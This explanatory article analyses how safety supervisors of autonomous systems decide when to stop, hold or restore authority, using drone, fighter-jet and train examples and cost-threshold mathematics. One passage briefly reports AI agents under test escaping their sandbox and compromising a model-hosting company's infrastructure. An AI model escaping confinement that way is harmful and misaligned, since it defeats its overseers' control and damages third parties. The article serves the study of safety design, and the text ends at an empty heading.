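# Containment bias in autonomous systems: when a safety supervisor should stop or hold instead of continuing the mission

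## What a safety supervisor does and what it means to bias it toward stopping

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a driverless train, a delivery drone or a software agent that edits files on a company's computers. Many have two layers of control. The mission controller pursues the task, and it is often a learned program, such as a neural network, whose behavior engineers cannot fully verify in advance. The safety supervisor is a separate, usually simpler layer that monitors the mission controller. It can block a command, hand control to a backup controller or stop the system. The resulting condition, such as standing still, circling or shutting down, is called the fallback state.

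Containment bias is a supervisor's built-in tendency to stop, hold or withhold authority when the evidence is unclear. A supervisor with a strong containment bias grounds a drone on weak signs of trouble and keeps it grounded until someone shows it is fit to fly. A supervisor with a weak bias lets the drone fly until danger is nearly certain and restores its authority as soon as the danger passes. Engineers who work on the problem speak of conservatism, nuisance activations and false alarms, and "containment bias" is not an established technical term.

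### One intervention from start to finish

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which a human pilot acted as the mission controller. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another jet, radioed three times for the student to recover.

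The aircraft carried a supervisor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It projects the path the aircraft would follow if it began a standard recovery, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the supervisor takes the controls. It did so at about the time of the instructor's third call, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS holds this maneuver until the aircraft is on a course clear of the terrain, then releases the controls. This last step, called authority restoration, gives the mission controller permission to act again.

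This was a relatively easy intervention. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response to an imminent crash. The emergency also ends within seconds, so it is obvious when to return control.

A delivery drone over a town is a harder case. Suppose it has four rotors and is carrying medicine when its satellite receiver starts to report positions that disagree with its other sensors. The motors and battery are fine, but the margin of error on its position has grown from a few meters to the width of several streets, and it may be above a park or a school playground. It could fly on, turn back, hover, land where it is, or cut its motors and descend by parachute. Each option puts someone at risk, including the patient waiting for the medicine.

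On 25 January 2019, a drone carrying laboratory samples for Swiss Post came down in Lake Zurich. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 223904* reproduces the investigators' conclusion that a short circuit probably cut power to the GPS receiver. The drone could no longer determine its position, so its flight termination system switched off all four motors and ejected a parachute, as designed. Its maker, Matternet, then fitted redundant GPS and power systems, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Swiss Post Suspends Drone Delivery Service After Second Crash*.

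On 9 May the termination system of another Matternet drone triggered about a minute after take-off in Zurich. The system had worked over the lake, but this time the rope to the parachute broke. The drone hit the forest floor without slowing, and people not far away did not hear the warning signal, according to *Safety recommendation no. 553* (2019) from the STSB, Switzerland's transport accident investigators.

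### Three decisions, each with its own bias

Whoever designs a supervisor has to settle when it takes over, which fallback state it enters and when it gives authority back.

The rule for taking over can produce two kinds of error. A false stop is an intervention when continuing would have been safe. A missed hazard is a failure to intervene when continuing leads to harm. For the drone over the town, a false stop would be a parachute descent onto a busy street when the receiver would have recovered two seconds later. A missed hazard would be a flight into the side of a building because the drone had the wrong position. False stops are harder to identify afterwards because they leave no crash to investigate, and confirming one requires knowing how the flight would have ended if it had continued.

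Taking over at the right moment does not help much if the fallback is wrong for the situation. According to *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, handing control back to an operator, the simplest fallback, is the safest response to some changes but unsafe after others. The guidance bases the choice on the particular system's safety analysis, and its entry for practical advice reads "To be determined". One common middle course is a safe hold, in which the system keeps itself functioning and under control, suspends the mission and waits for instructions.

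Restoring authority is easy to overlook because the emergency seems to be over by then. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched supervisors, which return control as soon as the triggering condition clears, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition such as a human operator's approval. A latched supervisor can end in lockout, where the mission controller stays without authority after the original trigger has cleared. Too much caution in restoring authority means lost service. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems in continuous compliance with their authorizations, argues that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent also have a reason to hide faults from the supervisor instead of correcting them.

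These settings vary independently. An elevator door reopens at the slightest sign of an obstruction, so its supervisor is strongly biased toward intervening, but the fallback is mild and the door tries to close again a few seconds later. Hobbs and colleagues cite elevators as a case where false alarms are tolerable, because a rider can nearly always take the stairs. Auto GCAS is biased against taking over. Its designers counted an activation as nuisance-free only if it came after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. But its fallback is a violent pull at five times the force of gravity, and it returns control as soon as it can. The Zurich drones' fallback shuts off the motors and deploys a parachute, so a drone cannot resume its flight when the GPS signal returns.

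So one cannot call a supervisor cautious or lax without saying in which respect. How easily it should trigger depends partly on what its fallback does. Triggering at the slightest sign of trouble is tolerable when the fallback is gentle and brief, but would be reckless if the fallback were to deploy a parachute over a town.

### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

Engineers describe the underlying difference with two older terms, fail-safe and fail-operational. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by going to a safe state, while a fail-operational system has to keep performing its function because stopping would itself be dangerous. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the definitions in use and found overlaps, contradictions and no agreed standard. Some of the definitions also restrict how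 authority is restored, allowing a fail-safe system to leave its safe state only after an extra measure such as an external reset.

They also report an observation by Kopetz, a writer on real-time computing, that the safe state belongs to the object under control, not to the computer controlling it. A train's computer can stop working completely without harm if the brakes then come on. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) accordingly uses a failed train that comes to a halt as its example of a safe failure, and treats recovery, in which the operator takes the train out of service, as a separate step.

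An aircraft in flight cannot simply halt, because it is still moving and still needs lift even if its flight computer fails. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), writing on avionics, therefore define a fault-tolerant system as one that provides continuous, safe operation in the presence of faults. A fixed-wing aircraft comes closest to stopping when it flies a loiter circle, a closed path it can repeat in safe airspace. This provides more time, but only until fuel runs low, and someone or something must still land the aircraft.

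Stopping is usually safe for a train, but not always. In November 1996 a train carrying trucks entered the Channel Tunnel on fire. The policy at the time was to drive on and fight the fire on the English side. The driver stopped 19 kilometers in after an indication of a serious fault, and thick smoke enveloped the locomotive and the passenger coach. Everyone escaped through the service tunnel, but a stop that would have been routine in open country had left them beside the fire. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machinery, adds that halting one train affects others across the network, and that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent.

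For a walking robot, refusing a stop can be the cautious choice, because a humanoid told to stop in mid-stride may topple. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) tests rules that predict whether a stop will succeed and, if not, pass the robot to a separate controller for falling. Of 797 stops that ended in failure, one rule wrongly approved 144. With a longer prediction window, the same rule approved only 38 but rejected 1,350 stops that would have worked, up from 873. The dangerous error here is stopping when the stop will fail, so a designer who equated caution with stopping would have tuned the rule the wrong way.

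The delivery drone is an intermediate case between the train and the aircraft. It can hover in place, but hovering drains the battery, and holding a fixed position in the wind requires the position estimate that has just become unreliable.

### Where the question comes from

Railways faced the problem early. Bloomfield and Rushby trace a progression from signaling procedures that kept two trains off the same track, through automatic interlocks, to computer-run protection systems. Perez notes that in 1893 the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed.

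The two-layer design described above owes most to the Simplex architecture. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe it as a framework in which control may switch from an unverified controller to a backup to keep a system safe. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates its development to twenty years earlier, in the 1990s. The design remains in use, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) calls it foundational. That paper also describes a variant, Neural Simplex, in which the backup passes some information to the complex controller to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. So control engineers were already trying to limit excess stopping, though they didn't call it containment bias.

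More recent writing emphasizes permission over control signals. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher who writes on military autonomy for the Modern War Institute at West Point, treats what a machine may do without new human input as a state that can shrink and grow while the machine runs. The documentation for Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, a small robot whose permissions follow a computed trust score, uses the terms "safe hold" and "lockout". The design is complete but the hardware is still being built, so the testbed offers terminology but no physical results yet. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) applies similar ideas to software agents, giving an agent a halt state for when its authority to act is undefined and a separate recovery loop for leaving that state.

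In AI safety, "containment" more often means confinement: keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. Perez recounts a confinement failure from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. Some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Containment bias instead concerns how readily a supervisor suspends a system's permission to act and how slowly it gives that permission back. The supervisor of the drone over the town can be too quick or too slow to stop it, even though the drone has no sandbox. This sense of containment is closer to the one used in computer security, where *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) notes that containment is the restriction that comes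 before recovery.

### When in doubt, stop?

The intuition in favor of stopping is strong. Oktenli argues in another article for the Modern War Institute that a system should pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization does not arrive. Machines act faster than people can review, so if the default is to continue, any action that finishes before a person can intervene has in practice happened without authority. A delayed action can often be taken later, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong target. Perez gives a civilian example of failing to stop. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

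The opposing view is that stopping can itself hurt people. Pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure the riders, and a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane puts the people behind it at risk. The makers of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, took this view seriously enough to rank preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

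An opponent can also exploit a bias toward stopping. If a weapon loses permissions whenever its sensors degrade, an enemy has a reason to jam it continuously. Oktenli raises this objection and replies that leaving full authority in place does not defeat the jamming and lets the weapon act on bad evidence. Although Oktenli firmly advocates failing toward inaction, the proposed restriction is partial. The weapon loses permission to engage but may still navigate, observe, relay data or return to a designated area.

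It is hard to say how often supervisors miss hazards or stop unnecessarily. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 entries kept for analysis. That is good evidence that missed hazards are common among recorded harms. It is much weaker evidence about false stops, because a database of harms is unlikely to include an unnecessary stop that hurts nobody, even one that cancels many deliveries.

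## Setting the threshold: how the costs of error decide when to stop

Even without good counts of missed hazards and false stops, a designer can work out how many false stops are worth accepting to prevent one missed hazard. That number depends on how much harm each error does.

### The basic rule

Suppose there is a probability p that continuing will lead to harm, and that the harm would cost H. Continuing then has an expected cost of p × H, which is the average loss over many such occasions. Stopping costs S. This figure has to cover everything the stop brings with it, including the lost mission, the wear on equipment and the chance that the fallback itself hurts someone. If a stop always prevents the harm, stopping is cheaper when S is less than p × H, which means when

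p > S/H.

Some stops fail to prevent the harm. If a stop works only with probability e, a system that stops pays S and still suffers the harm with probability p(1 − e). Stopping is cheaper when S + p(1 − e)H < pH, which simplifies to

p > S/(eH).

A fallback that works half the time therefore doubles the threshold.

Doctors have used the same rule since the 1970s, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, derive it for a clinician choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively. When treatment neutralizes the disease, the threshold is the welfare a healthy patient loses through treatment (S) divided by the welfare a sick patient loses without it (H). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*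 gives two contrasting examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

A variant of the rule applies when stopping has a cost only if it was unnecessary, so hard braking that saves a pedestrian counts as having no cost. The threshold is then the cost of a false stop divided by the combined cost of a false stop and a missed hazard, a formula that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits to Charles Elkan. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) suggests that a designer might count an unnoticed collision as ten times worse than a false alarm. By Elkan's formula, the car should then sound its alarm when the probability of a collision passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. When a missed hazard is hundreds of times worse than a false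 stop, the rule and this variant give almost the same threshold.

### The drone over the town

Suppose that for the delivery drone with the unreliable position signal, crashing into a building or a person costs 1,000,000 arbitrary units and abandoning the delivery costs 1,000. If landing carried no risk, the supervisor should land the drone whenever the chance of a crash exceeds a threshold of 0.1%.

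But suppose an emergency landing in a town has a 1% chance of doing 500,000 units of harm, perhaps by hitting a cyclist. That adds 5,000 to the expected harm from stopping, for a total of 6,000, and raises the threshold to 0.6%. With a 2% chance of the same harm, the total is 11,000 and the threshold is 1.1%. Most of the total now comes from the landing rather than the lost delivery, so a more reliable parachute would justify a much lower threshold, while less urgent cargo would hardly change it.

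The rule adds together losses that fall on different people. A canceled flight is a loss to the delivery company and its customer, while a crash is a loss to a stranger on the ground. Someone has to decide how many lost deliveries an injury is worth. If the company sets H too low, the supervisor will be too lax, even though the formula makes its threshold look justified.

### Why most alarms can be false and still worth obeying

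The rule requires the probability of a hazard, but a detector provides only an alarm. To turn an alarm into a probability, the designer needs the base rate, which is how often hazards occur.

Suppose the drone's detector raises the alarm on 99% of flights with a real hazard (its sensitivity) and on 1% of safe flights (its false alarm rate). Hazards occur on 1 flight in 10,000. In a million flights, there are 100 hazards, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 flights. Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, so the probability of a hazard after an alarm is about 0.98%.

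About 99 alarms in 100 are false, but the supervisor should still land at every alarm if the threshold is 0.6%. Without a supervisor, crashes would cost 100 million units over the million flights. Landing at every alarm costs about 61 million, plus 1 million for the one hazard the detector misses. At the 1.1% threshold, where landing is more dangerous, the same policy costs about 112 million, and the company would do better to ignore the detector. The proportion of false alarms is the same in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to show that a supervisor is too cautious.

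In signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, the best setting for an alarm depends on how probable the signal was beforehand and on the values of all four outcomes: hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences (*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, 2020). For the drone, the evidence must multiply the odds of a hazard by about 60 before landing is the better choice at the 0.6% threshold, and by about 111 at the 1.1% threshold. This detector's alarm multiplies the odds by 99, which is enough for the first threshold but not the second. If bad weather raised the base rate to 1 flight in 1,000, the same alarm would mean a hazard probability of 9%, and landing would be right at either threshold. A supervisor that ignores the weather will therefore be too cautious on some days or too lax on others.

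### Spurious trips

Oil and gas engineers have long had to account for the harm caused by false stops. Their plants use safety instrumented systems, sets of sensors, logic units and valves that shut down a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers call a shutdown without cause a spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list the consequences as lost production, stress on the equipment, and hazards while the plant is being restored.

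*Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, adds that false alarms can make users lose confidence in a system. It also gives examples in which the stop itself is dangerous, such as an airbag that inflates during normal driving. Spurious trips can start with an equipment fault, with a misleading signal, as when reflected sunlight triggers a fire detector, or with a real flame from welding.

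Fail-safe design makes the problem worse. A valve that closes whenever it loses power will also close when only the power supply has failed. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* calls this a side effect of fail-safe design and recommends estimating how often it will happen.

Industry sources treat spurious activations inconsistently. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, classes them as "safe failures", while OREDA, a reliability database, classes them as critical because they interrupt production. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, requires an estimate of their rate but does not say how to use it. Designers who take the label "safe failure" literally will leave the danger of the fallback out of S. For the drone, this would put the threshold at 0.1% when it should be at least 0.6%.

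### Letting several detectors vote

Designers can reduce errors by installing several detectors, or channels, and combining their outputs by vote. In a k-out-of-n arrangement, the supervisor stops the system when at least k of the n channels signal a stop.

Let m be the probability that one channel misses a hazard and f the probability that it gives a false alarm, and assume that the channels fail independently.

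- **1-out-of-2:** either channel can stop the drone. It misses a hazard only if both channels do, with probability m². It stops falsely if either channel gives a false alarm, with probability 2f − f².
- **2-out-of-2:** both channels must agree. The probability of a miss is now 2m − m², and that of a false stop is f².
- **2-out-of-3:** any two channels can stop the drone. It misses a hazard if at least two channels do, with probability 3m² − 2m³. Its probability of a false stop is 3f² − 2f³.

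Lundteigen and Rausand show that a system that stops when at least k of its n channels signal a stop avoids a false stop only if at least n − k + 1 channels don't signal. Changing k to make false stops rarer therefore makes missed stops more common, and vice versa.

The table shows the results when both error rates are 1% per channel. The last column applies them to the drone, with 6,000 units as the cost of a stop. Flying without a supervisor would cost 100 million units.

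| Arrangement | Missed hazards | False stops | Cost per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 61.6 million |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.01% | 1.99% | 120.0 million |
| 2-out-of-2 | 1.99% | 0.01% | 3.2 million |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2.4 million |

The 1-out-of-2 arrangement misses the fewest hazards, but it costs more than having no supervisor at all because the drone lands even when the channels disagree. With equal error rates, one alarm and one silence cancel out, leaving the probability of a hazard at its original 1 in 10,000. This arrangement beats 2-out-of-2 only if hazards are so common that landing would be justified before either channel had reported. A third channel can reduce missed hazards and false alarms at the same time, which explains much of the appeal of 2-out-of-3 voting.

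These figures all assume that the channels fail independently. A common-cause fault affects several channels together, and β is the fraction of failures that have a common cause. If β is 10% and each channel misses 1% of hazards, common-cause faults alone make a 2-out-of-3 system miss 0.1% of hazards. That is more than three times the total in the table, and adding more channels with the same weakness will not reduce it.

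The effect is even larger for faults that accumulate over years. For a 2-out-of-3 system, Lundteigen and Rausand give the rate of spurious trips from internal faults as

6[(1 − β)λ]² × T + βλ,

where λ is the rate at which each channel activates falsely and T is the average time needed to restore it. Suppose each channel activates falsely once in ten years, restoring it takes a day, and β is again 10%. Two independent faults would then coincide about once in 7,500 years, but shared faults would trip the system about once a century. Almost the entire rate comes from β, a number that is hard to know. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, which presents field reports from the Norwegian oil and gas industry, notes that few people outside the nuclear industry had studied such failures systematically. Nor can a designer assume that β is the same for missed hazards and false stops.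 A stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing when it should, but cannot make it close too early.

On the drone, three satellite receivers protect against one broken receiver but not against a jammer, which disrupts all three. Three copies of the same neural network, fed the same image, amount to one channel. A satellite receiver, a camera and a radio beacon on the ground share fewer weaknesses.

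### The value of waiting

The supervisor can often gather more information before choosing between landing and flying on, though the analysis so far has assumed it must choose immediately. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed the value of waiting when one of the choices is irreversible.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which is permanent, or leave it alone, which keeps both choices open. A planner who makes a final decision today can expect at best the larger of E[preserve] and E[develop], where E is the expected benefit. A planner who waits learns what each choice is really worth and then takes the better one, which gives E[the larger of preserve and develop]. The second quantity is never smaller than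 the first, because a planner who waits can still do whatever the other planner would have done. The difference is the option value, which does not depend on the planner being risk-averse.

Suppose the drone's alarm has sounded, the hazard probability is 0.98% and landing costs 6,000. Flying on has an expected cost of about 9,800, so landing is better. Suppose the drone can instead hover for thirty seconds to restart its receiver and determine for certain whether the hazard is real. Hovering costs 500 in battery charge and added risk. The drone then has to land in only 0.98% of cases, which adds about 59 on average. The total expected cost of hovering is about 559, less than a tenth of the cost of landing immediately.

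This result depends on the drone learning something while it waits. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. If the receiver is no clearer after thirty seconds, the drone has lost 500 units and still has to land. Waiting also loses its advantage if the opportunity closes in the meantime, since the medicine may spoil or the battery may run too low to reach a safe landing place. In space, the wait for another chance can be long. The NASA probe NEAR aborted an engine burn in 1998 and reached its asteroid more than a year late.

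Option value favors actions that leave other choices open, and only some ways of stopping do. Hovering keeps them open, but cutting the motors and releasing a parachute is irreversible. A supervisor may therefore have good reason to be quick to hold but slow to terminate, even though both count as stopping. The off-switch game in AI alignment theory uses the related idea that a machine unsure of what people want can gain by leaving the decision to them.

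Slowing down is also possible, but economists disagree about whether the argument extends to such choices of degree. Several earlier papers concluded that it often fails there, but Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it holds widely, and that the two real exceptions they discuss are probably unimportant in practice. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica where the option value was much less important than getting the ordinary valuations right. A designer with rough estimates of S and H may likewise gain more from improving them than from estimating the option value.

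### When nobody knows the probability

A new aircraft or a newly trained controller may have too short a record for anyone to say how probable a hazard is. The economist Frank Knight called this situation "uncertainty" and used "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known.

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to decide whether to stop. If engineers can say only that the probability lies between 2% and 10%, the supervisor should land the drone, because the whole range is above both of its thresholds. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) recommends this kind of break-even analysis to regulators.

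Dominitz and Manski describe a rule called minimax regret that can be used when the range includes the threshold. Regret is the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice for the true probability, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the hazard probability is between 0 and 2%, and landing costs 6,000. If the drone flies on and the true probability is 2%, the expected cost is 20,000 instead of 6,000, a regret of 14,000. If the drone lands and the true probability is 0, the regret is 6,000. Landing has the smaller maximum regret, so the drone should land. If landing costs 11,000, the largest regrets are 9,000 for flying on and 11,000 for landing, so the drone should fly on. In effect, the rule compares the middle of the range with the threshold, so under this rule, not knowing the exact probability is not in itself a reason to stop.

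In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires those who propose an activity to prove it safe, even when the evidence of danger is speculative. A supervisor built on this principle would withhold authority from the mission controller until someone showed that continuing was safe.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong form of the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every course of action creates some risk. Long testing of new medicines keeps dangerous ones off the market but also delays those that would save lives. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people focus on one risk and overlook the rest. With the drone over the town, landing is a precaution against a crash, but flying on is a precaution against hitting a child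 in the playground and against harm to the patient.

One reply is to restrict the principle to the worst cases. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would apply it only when the potential harm is systemic and could end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. This answers much of the objection, since the ordinary costs of caution are not ruinous. But it leaves most supervisors without guidance, because the disasters they guard against, such as a drone crash, are local.

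In the 2024 paper, Sunstein examines a broader version by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who draws on John Rawls's defense of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner illustrates this with two gambles whose odds are unknown. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. The second is sensible because three conditions hold: you have no reliable probabilities, you care little about the extra $50, and being shot is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

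A drone that has not yet taken off may come close to meeting these conditions. Keeping it on the ground usually does little harm, and a crash could kill someone. Once it is over a town, the case for stopping is much weaker, because an emergency landing could kill someone too.

Sunstein responds that the argument is nearly trivial when avoiding a catastrophe requires giving up almost nothing, and that real disputes arise when it requires giving up a great deal. Still, he rejects the common objection that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk, because it assumes probabilities that nobody has. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what would be lost by avoiding it. Other philosophers doubt that any general principle is available. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured common intuitions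 about caution. Earlier proofs showed that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other decision criteria, and Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends those proofs to cases where the probabilities are deeply uncertain.

Sometimes a designer can change the options so that both continuing and stopping become less risky. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) calls for such "risk-superior moves" as well as for weighing one risk against another. For example, a route along a river would make both a crash and an emergency landing less dangerous to people on the ground.

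The most useful argument for a bias toward stopping concerns surprises, which Dominitz and Manski take from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. Suppose people understand the consequences of the safe option well, while those of the other option depend heavily on things nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will underestimate the harm from the other option. To turn this into a test, Dominitz and Manski have the designer give some weight to the possibility that none of the foreseen situations is the true one, and estimate the safe option's minimum advantage in that case. If the weight times that minimum advantage exceeds the other option's advantage in the foreseen situations, the safe option is the better choice.

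Suppose the known hazards give the drone a 0.3% chance of crashing. Flying on then has an expected cost of 3,000 units and landing 6,000, so flying on is better by 3,000. If the designer gives unforeseen situations a weight of 1%, landing becomes the better choice once it would save more than 300,000 units in those situations. The designer has no formula for choosing the 1%, but using the test at least means stating how much unexplained caution the supervisor contains.

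A bias toward stopping is reasonable only if surprises come mainly from continuing. That is plausible when a new neural network is flying the drone and the fallback is a simple maneuver that has worked thousands of times. In Zurich in May 2019, however, the surprise came from the fallback, a parachute whose rope broke.

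## How the supervisor detects that the system is close to its limits

The supervisor of a moving machine often uses speeds and distances instead of probabilities. It predicts where the machine is heading and tests whether the backup controller could still prevent an accident from there. Engineers then account for the consequences of errors only indirectly, through the safety margins they build into the prediction.

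### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, the supervisor decides when to switch from the mission controller to the backup by repeating four steps, often many times a second:

1. The mission controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle or an acceleration.
2. The supervisor predicts the state that would follow, including the machine's position and speed.
3. It tests whether that state lies in the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe.
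4. If the state is in the set, the action goes ahead. If not, the supervisor discards the action and the backup controller takes over.

A supervisor that only checked whether something had already gone wrong could act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable set by two conditions: every state in the set is safe, and when the backup controller acts from any state in the set, the next state is also in the set. Because the second condition applies again at each new state, the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. The set therefore depends on the backup as well as on the hazard. Better brakes, for example, enlarge the set, so the mission controller can go closer to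 an obstacle before the backup takes over.

Engineers can work out the recoverable set in advance, which makes the test fast. For complicated machines, though, the methods that produce a provably safe set tend to leave out many recoverable states. The supervisor can instead simulate the backup's maneuver and check whether it ends safely. This takes more computing while the machine is running, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the forecast can become less accurate as the simulated maneuver gets longer.

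### How a cautious model becomes a bias toward stopping

Consider a vehicle moving at 10 m/s toward an obstacle, with a backup controller that simply brakes. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the vehicle travels 5 m before it starts to slow and another 12.5 m while braking. The supervisor must act at least 17.5 m before the obstacle.

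Suppose the engineers are unsure about the road surface and, to be safe, assume a deceleration of 2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 25 m, and the supervisor acts at 30 m. The vehicle now brakes 1.25 seconds earlier, although nobody decided that it should stop more often. On a dry road, it will make a false stop for every pedestrian who would have left the lane in that time. It will also drive more slowly where its view is limited. If a bend limits its view to 17.5 m, the supervisor allows only about 7.4 m/s, compared with 10 m/s under the original assumption.

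On an icy road, the lower figure of 2 m/s² may be correct. If the supervisor assumes 4 m/s² there, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. Assuming 2 m/s² is therefore a containment bias only on roads where the vehicle can brake harder than that. A sensor that measured road grip would reduce both false stops and missed hazards, which no single fixed value can do.

Margins also add up. If one team allows for a one-second delay, another assumes braking at 2 m/s² and a third adds a 5 m buffer, the supervisor acts at 40 m, more than twice the necessary distance. Each margin may be defensible, but nobody has weighed the total against the false stops it causes.

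Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated rover, where margins make up about half the distance at which the supervisor takes over. The rover can brake to a halt from its top speed of 0.8 m/s in 20 cm. The supervisor takes over about 41 cm from an obstacle because the researchers required 20 cm of clearance and added 1 cm for gaps between the distance sensors.

### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

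A Simplex supervisor either accepts an action or rejects it. A safety filter changes the action as little as it can. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, written h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the mission controller asked for.

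In the braking example, let h be the distance to a stopping point just short of the obstacle, and let the mission controller command the speed directly. Since h shrinks at the vehicle's speed, the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α at 0.4 per second, and ignoring the delay, the filter starts slowing a vehicle moving at 10 m/s when it is 25 m from the stopping point, by 4 m/s² at first and more gently after that. With α at 0.2, it starts at 50 m and slows the vehicle by 2 m/s² at first. Lowering α to give passengers a smoother ride therefore also makes the supervisor intervene earlier.

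Switching to full braking is abrupt, and a vehicle near the boundary can flip back and forth between controllers, an effect called chatter that wears out its parts. According to Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, a switching supervisor also generally handles one or a few constraints at a time and can be more conservative than a filter, which can satisfy many at once. They credit filters with eliminating chatter, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter among the filters' weaknesses, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly.

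A filter also has to find a permitted command, and sometimes none exists. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes a flight simulator experiment in which 28 people identified ships along a coast while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. Armed ships damaged any aircraft that came within range. One version of the autopilot followed a fixed search pattern and left the person to steer around the danger zones. The other avoided the zones automatically, using a route planner and control barrier functions.

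Both versions took negligible damage when there were few ships. When there were many, the filter greatly reduced the damage, but missions took longer. In a few runs, the ships left the filter with no command that satisfied every constraint. The filter gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into the danger zones unless the person noticed and took over. People using the filter may also have followed events less closely. When asked about the busier scene, 44% of them answered correctly, compared with 70% of those using the simpler autopilot, but the two groups were asked different questions, so their answers are hard to compare.

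### What supervisors cost in experiments

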